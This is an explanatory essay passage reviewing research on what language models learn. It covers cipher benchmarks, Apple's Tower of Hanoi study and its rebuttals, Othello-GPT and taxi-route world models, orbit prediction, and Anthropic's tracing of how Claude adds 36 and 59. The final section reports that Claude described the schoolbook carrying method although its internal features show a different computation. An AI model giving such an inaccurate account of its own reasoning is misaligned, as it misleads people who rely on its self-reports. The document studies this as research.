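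With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. It scored 100 per cent at forming acronyms from the first letters of words, which is a common task, and 99.9 per cent at forming them from the second letters, which is rare. Scores this high could hide a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. They asked o1 to sort words that all began with "i", and to decode messages whose answers were less likely. On the harder versions, o1 again did better with alphabetical order than with reverse order, and better with a shift of 13 than with 12. It also used far more reasoning tokens for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones, even where its accuracy was almost the same.

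McCoy and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction and reasoning training both affected o1's performance. That is plausible, but it makes their approach harder to refute. If reasoning training explains the improvement and next-word prediction explains the remaining errors, almost any mixture of improvement and error fits. The approach predicts which of two cases will be harder, but not how much harder or whether further training will eliminate the difference.

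Ciphers were still difficult for language models in tests from 2025. *CipherBank* (2025) used a wider range of ciphers, and the two best models it tested, Claude 3.5 and o1, scored 45 and 41 per cent. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got between 0 and 36 per cent of ordinary-language items exactly right at a shift of 12, depending on the test condition. One item with made-up words was "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which decodes to "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o correctly explained how to decode it but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second made-up word correctly but replaced the first with an English word.

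By April 2026, the chatbots in an informal test by the programming blog Invent with Python (2026) could read a message at a shift of 13 without being told it was in cipher. One of OpenAI's models took seven seconds. The message was an ordinary English request at the most common shift, so this was the easiest case and provides little evidence about the gap. A better test would use text that favours no answer. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes asking models which shift produced a random string of letters. Every shift fits a random string equally well, so a consistent preference has to come from the model. The paper applies this test to small versions of Gemma and Llama. How much of the effect remains in the strongest models of 2026 is unknown, and the results for o1 suggest that only difficult items would reveal it.

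### Apple's puzzles

A coded sentence is short, so a cipher mainly tests whether a model can apply a rule to unlikely text. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested how long models can keep applying a rule, using four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.

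The solution is simple to describe. To move n discs, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. A program repeats the same instruction for each smaller stack. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves with three discs, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Each additional disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, but the program stays the same.

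The researchers compared models that reason before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with "thinking" switched on and DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that answer directly. They collected 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point, they also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limit.

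Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue pieces change sides. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence that the models are poor at following logical steps, since carrying out a known method should be much easier than finding one.

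### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of it. It argued that the models had reached the limit on the length of their answers or had chosen to stop. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at about ten tokens per move, a solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could produce 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, so the argument depends more on the claim that the models chose to stop.

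A model that stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the lists contain wrong moves early on. With eight discs, the first typically comes at around move 40 of 255. That is a good answer for puzzles of this size, though some models may well have abbreviated the longest solutions. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs.

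Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents must share a boat without any actor being left with a rival agent. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the original study counted every attempt as a failure. The revised paper drops these cases. This removes some of the zero scores, but performance still collapses, because the models had already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

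Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time, so the number of moves alone probably doesn't explain its failure on the 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web and that the model had seen few of them in training. The two puzzles would then differ much as common and rare cipher shifts do, though Shojaee and colleagues didn't count examples in a corpus as McCoy and colleagues did.

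### How small errors add up

A collapse can also come from a small, steady rate of error. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and mistakes are independent of each other, it completes T moves without a mistake with probability

P(no mistakes) = pᵀ

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time has about a 36 per cent chance of completing them all without error (0.999 to the power of 1,023), while a correct program does so every time.

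| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

The fall looks abrupt because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the eight-disc puzzles, which under the formula corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3 per cent per move. At that accuracy, it would solve only 3 per cent of nine-disc puzzles, so the expected number of successes in 25 attempts is less than one. The collapse that Shojaee and colleagues report at nine discs can therefore be explained without a sudden loss of ability.

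They object that random drawing of tokens isn't the main cause, because R1 failed even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the highest-scoring token. It failed slightly earlier, at eight discs. This rules out unlucky draws but not small errors in the scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are a more serious problem for the formula. The model made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but after move 100 with ten. If every move carried the same risk, the first mistake would come at the same point on average, however many discs there were.

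Later experiments separated carrying out a method from finding it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used ten discs with shuffled labels, so that a model couldn't recite a memorised solution, and supplied a rule for choosing which disc to move. The model had to write each move's number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for instance, is 1100, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the list of moves grew longer, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that this is not a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues could reply that reasoning includes carrying out steps reliably, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means.

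The errors also have different sources. *LEAD* (2026) found that most of the errors OpenAI's o4-mini made in the Tower of Hanoi were wrong choices of move, while most of its errors in Checker Jumping came from recording the new position wrongly after choosing the right move. The discs are individually numbered, so their positions are easier to track than those of identical checkers in a row.

Errors can also cause further errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for a long task, and found that they made more mistakes when the text already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it. Imitation is a natural explanation, since a list with errors in it is more likely to continue with errors than a clean one. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which Qwen3-4B,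 a small model, attempted a puzzle with seven discs. At move 23 it put disc 5 on top of disc 3, which is illegal. It then listed another 40 moves, and its answer ended with the claim that all the discs had arrived, although the shortest solution has 127 moves.

The same calculation shows how much small improvements in accuracy matter. At 99 per cent accuracy per move, a model has an even chance of completing 69 moves without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent this rises to 693 moves, and at 99.99 per cent to 6,931. A collapse at eight discs is therefore weak evidence of how far a slightly more accurate model would get.

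### Letting the model write the program

Lawsen also asked the models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves for 15 discs, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The full list would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran only a few trials and calls the results preliminary.

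For practical purposes this is enough, because a harness that can run code gets a correct list from a model that can't write one out itself. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, and a model may be reproducing one. The automation account would predict success here for the same reason. Their experiment avoids this problem by requiring the model to carry out the steps, but that is an unusual demand. A person who understood the method perfectly would probably make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand, and nobody would conclude that she didn't understand it.

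A harness can also make the model itself more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system of several components built around language models, which completed over a million steps without a mistake, about as many as a puzzle with 20 discs requires. To see how this is possible, suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 moves, and the harness asks for each move five times and keeps the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake is then about 99 per cent, compared with practically zero if the harness asks only once per move.

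The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true for ciphers. A model that writes "changed" instead of "chanted" because "changed" is more likely may make the same mistake in all five answers. Voting removes random errors but not a consistent bias toward likely text. To remove that bias, the harness needs a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a simulator that rejects illegal moves or a program that applies the cipher's rule.

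The intelligence account has most trouble explaining why the models don't benefit from the algorithm, since someone who understands a rule should be able to apply it to the eighth disc as well as the fifth. It can explain the failure as unreliability over many steps, and MAKER's success supports this. The claim that models only produce likely text explains the trouble with River Crossing well, but it explains the trouble with the Tower of Hanoi less well, because that solution is all over the web. Likelihood alone also doesn't explain how GPT-4o decoded "coptzh" into "zlmqwe".

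## Othello and taxi routes: what a network learns from sequences alone

Researchers can most easily work out what a network has learned when it is small and trained on sequences from a simple world, such as a board game, because they know the true state of that world at every step. These small networks have the same design and training goal as language models, predicting the next token, so researchers can use them to test the common inference that a network trained only to predict tokens contains only statistics about tokens.

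### A network trained on lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network they called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the lists record only the squares where players placed discs, such as F4.

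The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves. Four discs occupy the centre from the start, so the vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each remaining square. Each token began with a random vector, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. Nobody gave the network the rules either. The move it rated most likely was illegal 93.29 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent of the time afterwards.

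To check whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02 per cent. Memorisation can't explain that result, but "surface statistics" might. Li and colleagues use this term for a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process behind the sequence, for instance that one square often becomes playable soon after another.

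### Reading the board and changing it

While the network processes a game, each of its eight layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a separate, much smaller program trained to predict something from these numbers, in this case whether each square was empty, black or white. In the best layer, the probe got about 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. The comparison is necessary because a probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves in the activations. An untrained network's activations also carry such traces, but the probe predicted the board much less accurately from them.

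Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present. A payroll spreadsheet may contain employees' dates of birth even though no formula uses them. To find out whether a formula uses a cell, one has to change the cell and see whether the totals change.

Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc there differently, say as black instead of white. They left the list of moves unchanged and let the network finish its calculation. If the network used this stored board, it would predict moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the same moves as before.

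The predictions followed the altered board. Compared with the legal moves on that board, they averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missing ones. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers used boards that no legal game can produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. It is hard to see how correlations between moves could explain this, since no sequence of legal moves leads to such a board. The intervention is therefore much stronger evidence than the probe.

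The probe in these experiments was a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT stores each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, whereas the earlier linear probes had been trained to label discs black or white. With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent. These labels suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues could also change the stored board by adding a vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

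The result also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### How the network works out the board

Othello-GPT can't replay a game move by move in a single pass, flipping discs after each move as a programmer's loop would, because it has only eight layers and a game can have 60 moves. The post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence that it instead uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules of this kind, each of which applies if a certain number of discs need flipping in a certain direction before the line reaches a certain square. The evidence doesn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure. One commenter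 thought a large set of local rules might be close to the best a network of this design can do.

The network also seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completes its internal board. Late in a game, more of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a rough check may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions then, which suggests the network uses the board and the shortcuts together.

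These findings weaken the idea that Othello-GPT has discovered the rules as a person would state them. They don't support the view that it learned only surface statistics, because a rule about discs in a line is a rule about the board. In practice, the network's errors can differ from those of a classical program. A programmer's loop that flips discs correctly in one corner will do so in every corner, but a network with separate rules for each area can be right in one and wrong in another.

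### Valid directions from an impossible map

Legal moves are also easier to produce than they seem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a variant of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Players drop discs until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one seventh would still suggest a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions.

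The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a model that keeps track of positions should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow some continuations after one and not the other.

Researchers tested networks trained to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or southeast. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, and another from random walks through the streets. The first network gave a valid route 99 per cent of the time for new pairs of endpoints, and 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible. A probe could identify the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases.

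Vafa and colleagues then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random valid turn that kept the destination within reach. They did the same with two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on tournament games and the other on random games. The table shows how often the networks completed a valid route or game, and how often they treated two paths to the same position alike.

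| | Taxi, shortest routes | Taxi, random walks | Othello, tournament games | Othello, random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detours | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% | 66% | 99% |
| Detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% | 5% | 97% |
| Detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% | 1% | 99% |
| Same position, same continuations | 10% | 50% | 0% | 98% |

The training routes for the shortest-route network had about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1 per cent chance of a detour, about 32 per cent of routes of that length will contain at least one (1 − 0.99³⁸). The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail. A navigation program with a correct street map would calculate a new route.

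The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the strange streets. Vafa and colleagues argue that an incoherent map makes a model fragile. Their results support this for the shortest-route network, but the random-walk network coped with detours at half of all turns, so a network with an incoherent map can still be quite reliable.

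The original Othello-GPT result holds up under these stricter tests, at least for random games. The tournament version had the same design and training goal, but it learned from only about 112,000 games, all between players who were trying to win. Either the number of games or their lack of variety could explain its failure. The taxi experiments suggest that variety matters more. A third network learned from 31 million routes that varied with simulated traffic, over ten times as many as the shortest-route network. With detours at 1 per cent of turns, it still completed only 52 per cent of its routes. Drivers heading for a destination seldom turn the wrong way and recover, as a random walk constantly does.

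### Kepler or Newton

Accurate prediction without an explanation has a well-known precedent in astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and much else:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote the positions of the planets as tokens and trained a network to predict the next ones. Its predictions were almost perfect.

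The researchers then trained the network a little further to output forces, using a few correct examples. They reasoned that these should be enough if the network already relied on Newton's law. The forces it produced were poor. A program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the researchers applied the same program to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law all five times.

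This is good evidence that the network couldn't apply Newton's law to a new task. It is weaker evidence about what the network had already learned, since the further training may have failed to draw on it. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict the orbits, and the network didn't need to calculate forces to meet its training goal.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Without accurate distances, it could not calculate a force that depends on distance.

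Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates and varied the number of earlier positions that a network could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, as a standard approximation shows:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM × r(t) / |r(t)|³ × Δt²

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun at time t, Δt is the time between observations, and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. A network with 100 earlier positions can instead use Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to them and continuing along it.

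Probes suggested that the networks had learned these two methods. The table gives R², which is 1 if a probe recovers a quantity perfectly and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average.

| Earlier positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so in this case the better predictor was further from Newton's law. The experiment used a simpler simulation than the one from 2025, with the same pull from the sun in every orbit. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes alone, so their experiment, unlike the Othello ones, doesn't show that the networks use the quantities the probes found.

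### What the training goal leaves open

Different procedures can achieve the same training loss, so the training goal explains why a network is good at prediction but doesn't determine which procedure it learns. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and species have evolved many means of doing so, including eyes, hunger and nest-building. The way of life of Clark's nutcracker helps explain why the bird remembers places so well, but not how its brain stores them.

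The goal still influences what a network learns, because training rewards only distinctions that improve prediction. When Vafa and colleagues trained sequence models to write out the Othello board, the boards were often wrong, but they often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models had retained enough of the board to predict the next move. This fits the automation account, which holds that success at one task is no reason to trust a system with another. The imitation account also implies that a network would have trouble when a detour took it away from the kind of play or driving it had learned from.

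Neither account would have led anyone to expect a board inside Othello-GPT. The interventions on Othello-GPT are strong evidence against the claim that it learned only correlations between tokens. A defender could still call the board a statistic about tokens, since the list of moves determines it completely, but if "statistics" includes anything a network can calculate from its input, "only statistics" doesn't rule out a model of the world. The intelligence account predicts the board more naturally, but it would also have predicted a usable street map and Newton's law, and neither was found.

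One counterexample is enough to show that we can't infer a network's mechanism from its training goal. It doesn't show that any other network has a coherent internal world model, and the taxi networks show that accurate predictions don't establish this either. Othello is also very different from language. A list of moves determines the state of all 64 squares, and 20 million random games cover the possibilities very evenly, while ordinary text leaves out most of what it describes. Working out a board from move lists doesn't settle the octopus argument either, because that argument is about the connection between words and things outside language.

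In their orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models directly. They gave three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates of the force at the other positions were mostly poor. Newton's law is common in their training text, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems.

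In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues left only one possible seating. They then gave it different sets of clues that left the same seatings possible, and asked whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 judged the statements consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. The test is strict, because one disagreement in five statements counts as a failure. A model that judged each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 21 per cent, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 has an incoherent picture of the seating or applies a correct one unreliably.

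## How Claude adds 36 and 59, beside how a calculator does it

Commercial language models are far larger than the networks trained on Othello and taxi routes, and nobody has a complete description of what their training text is about. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless traces parts of what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One of their prompts was the sum 36 + 59.

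Addition is a useful case because we know exactly how a calculator does it. A simple calculator circuit works through the columns from right to left, as children learn to do at school. If a and b are the digits in a column and c is the carry from the previous column, then

digit = (a + b + c) mod 10

next carry = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0

For 36 + 59, the first column gives 6 + 9 = 15, so the circuit writes 5 and carries 1. The second column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and the answer is 95. Many machines do this in binary, using the same principle. Engineers chose the rule, and it works for any numbers the machine can hold.

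### Replacing neurons with readable features

A language model contains no such rule for an engineer to look up. Its neurons, the small units that do much of the calculation, are also hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes a way around this problem.

The researchers trained a substitute for the neurons in each layer. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million units called features. They trained it to reproduce the output of the original neurons while keeping few features active at a time. On average, about 235 were active per token. A person can often tell what a feature responds to by reading passages in which it is active, such as passages that mention Texas.

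For a given prompt, the researchers then calculated how much each feature contributes to each later one:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers could work backwards from the model's answer to the features that contributed to it. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the less important ones, and the researchers group features with similar roles by hand.

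The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside Claude and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a remembered association contributed to the answer along with the two steps.

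### Two paths to 95

To find out what the addition features respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, the graph showed several parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates another for sums near 92. A second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

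The paths combine by raising the scores of possible answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first path adds 3 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and the second adds 3 to the score of every number ending in 5. Only 95 gets both increases, so its score is at least 3 higher than any other number's. At temperature 1, the softmax then makes 95 at least 20 times as likely as any other number (e³ ≈ 20.1).

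A calculator can't complete the tens column until it has the carry from the ones. Claude gets the tens digit from its estimate of the sum's size and works out the last digit separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened but the size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. This looks like the correct tens digit combined with the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, Claude answered 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against reading too much into such answers.

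The feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. The network needs these entries because a feature becomes active when its inputs add up to more than a threshold. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, to represent "the sum is 5". The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so at least one of those pairs would also pass the threshold, although their sums are 4 and 6. The features for particular pairs provide an intermediate step that avoids this error.

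Claude also uses the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 when nobody has asked for a sum. In one text that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year. The feature is active there because the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Memorised two-digit sums could explain Claude's answer to 36 + 59, but they couldn't explain why it uses the same feature to predict the year of a journal volume.

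### Rules of thumb and rotating numbers

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found similar methods in models whose parameters are public: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough to answer simple arithmetic questions correctly. The researchers classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as rules of thumb. One neuron, for instance, is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such rules each slightly raise the score of 158. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

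*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a more unified method in three mid-sized models. They represent a number partly by its position on several circles, like the hand of a clock. On a circle that repeats after T numbers, the angle for n is

angle = 360° × n / T

To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. On a circle of 10, the number 36 is at the same place as 6, at 216°, and 59 is at the same place as 9, at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On a circle of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

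The circle of 100 would be enough if the angles were exact, but an error of 10° moves its answer by almost three. The same error moves the answer on the circle of 10 by less than a third. So the large circle gives a rough value and the small one gives an accurate last digit, much like the two paths in Claude. Ameisen and colleagues make the same comparison, though they also found features that don't fit it, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

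Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method they found an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues say the models have no robust algorithm. They may differ partly because they examined different things. A rule that looks simple when numbers are represented as points on a circle can look like many separate rules in individual neurons. In both accounts, the models neither carry digits nor look up complete sums.

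The last digit and a rough size are enough to work out 36 + 59, but they would not determine the middle digits of the sum of two six-digit numbers. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* describes how Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small network to add six-digit numbers accurately. They then copied its addition circuits into a new network, which used them for both addition and subtraction.

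*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its findings, says that models learn their own strategies during training, so no engineer wrote Claude's method. The automation account correctly groups Claude with the calculator, since both do a sum that a person would otherwise do. Its claim about likely word sequences predicts that Claude will get common sums right, but it doesn't predict the two paths. The imitation account explains where the correct answers came from but not the method, because Claude's training text is full of explanations of carrying, yet Claude adds in a different way. The sum itself gives the intelligence account little support, since a cheap calculator does it more reliably. Claude's use of the same feature in a journal citation is better evidence, because Claude had to recognise that addition applied there.

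### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had produced any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

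When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line that led to "habit". The same change at other tokens had no effect. They then planted either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the planted word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem that began "There once was a bot named Claude" continued "who tried to be helpful and green".

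Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) reported the same behaviour in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different technique. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the second line ended in "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it.

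The result contradicts the expectation that a model improvises because it produces one likely word at a time. It is compatible with the imitation account if imitating a planner can involve planning, since poets often choose a rhyme in advance and a network trained to predict their lines benefits from doing the same. The intelligence account would have implied planning without that added assumption, though the evidence covers only one line of verse at a time.

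### How much the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

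The substitute also reconstructs the neurons' output imperfectly, with an error of 21.7 per cent for Haiku. On a smaller, 18-layer test model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's in only half of the test cases, which excluded easily predicted tokens. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms to make up the difference, but they can't interpret these terms.

The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moved from one token to another. When Claude was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended, it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that features marking B as the correct option led to the answer, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The substitute can also reach the same output as the model through different steps, for instance by combining several into one.

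These limits matter less for the addition result than for most others, because the researchers could check each addition feature against all 10,000 sums, the changed answers came from Claude itself, and Nikankin and colleagues had found similar rules of thumb by a different method. According to Neuronpedia, a site for research on how models work internally, researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

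### The model's explanation of its own sum

After Claude answered 95, the researchers asked it to explain briefly how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not used the schoolbook method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because that improved its predictions. Nothing in the training required the explanation to match the calculation. The imitation account predicts this result better than either of the others, since the reply is what a person would normally give. The intelligence account also has to assume that a system can be intelligent without knowing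 how it does things, which is reasonable because people don't know how they do many things either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of reading, in which the brain turns lines and curves into words without our noticing how.

*Verbalizable Representations* examined which parts of its own processing a model can report. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. These patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, but they strongly influence what it reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered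 "Rugby".

Another experiment used a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued the passage, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no patterns for numbers were active. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, such patterns appeared and the model answered 46. When they replaced the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the model answered 65, but the same change did not affect where it broke its lines. The model used the line length in both tasks, but it only represented the length in a reportable form when the researchers asked for it.

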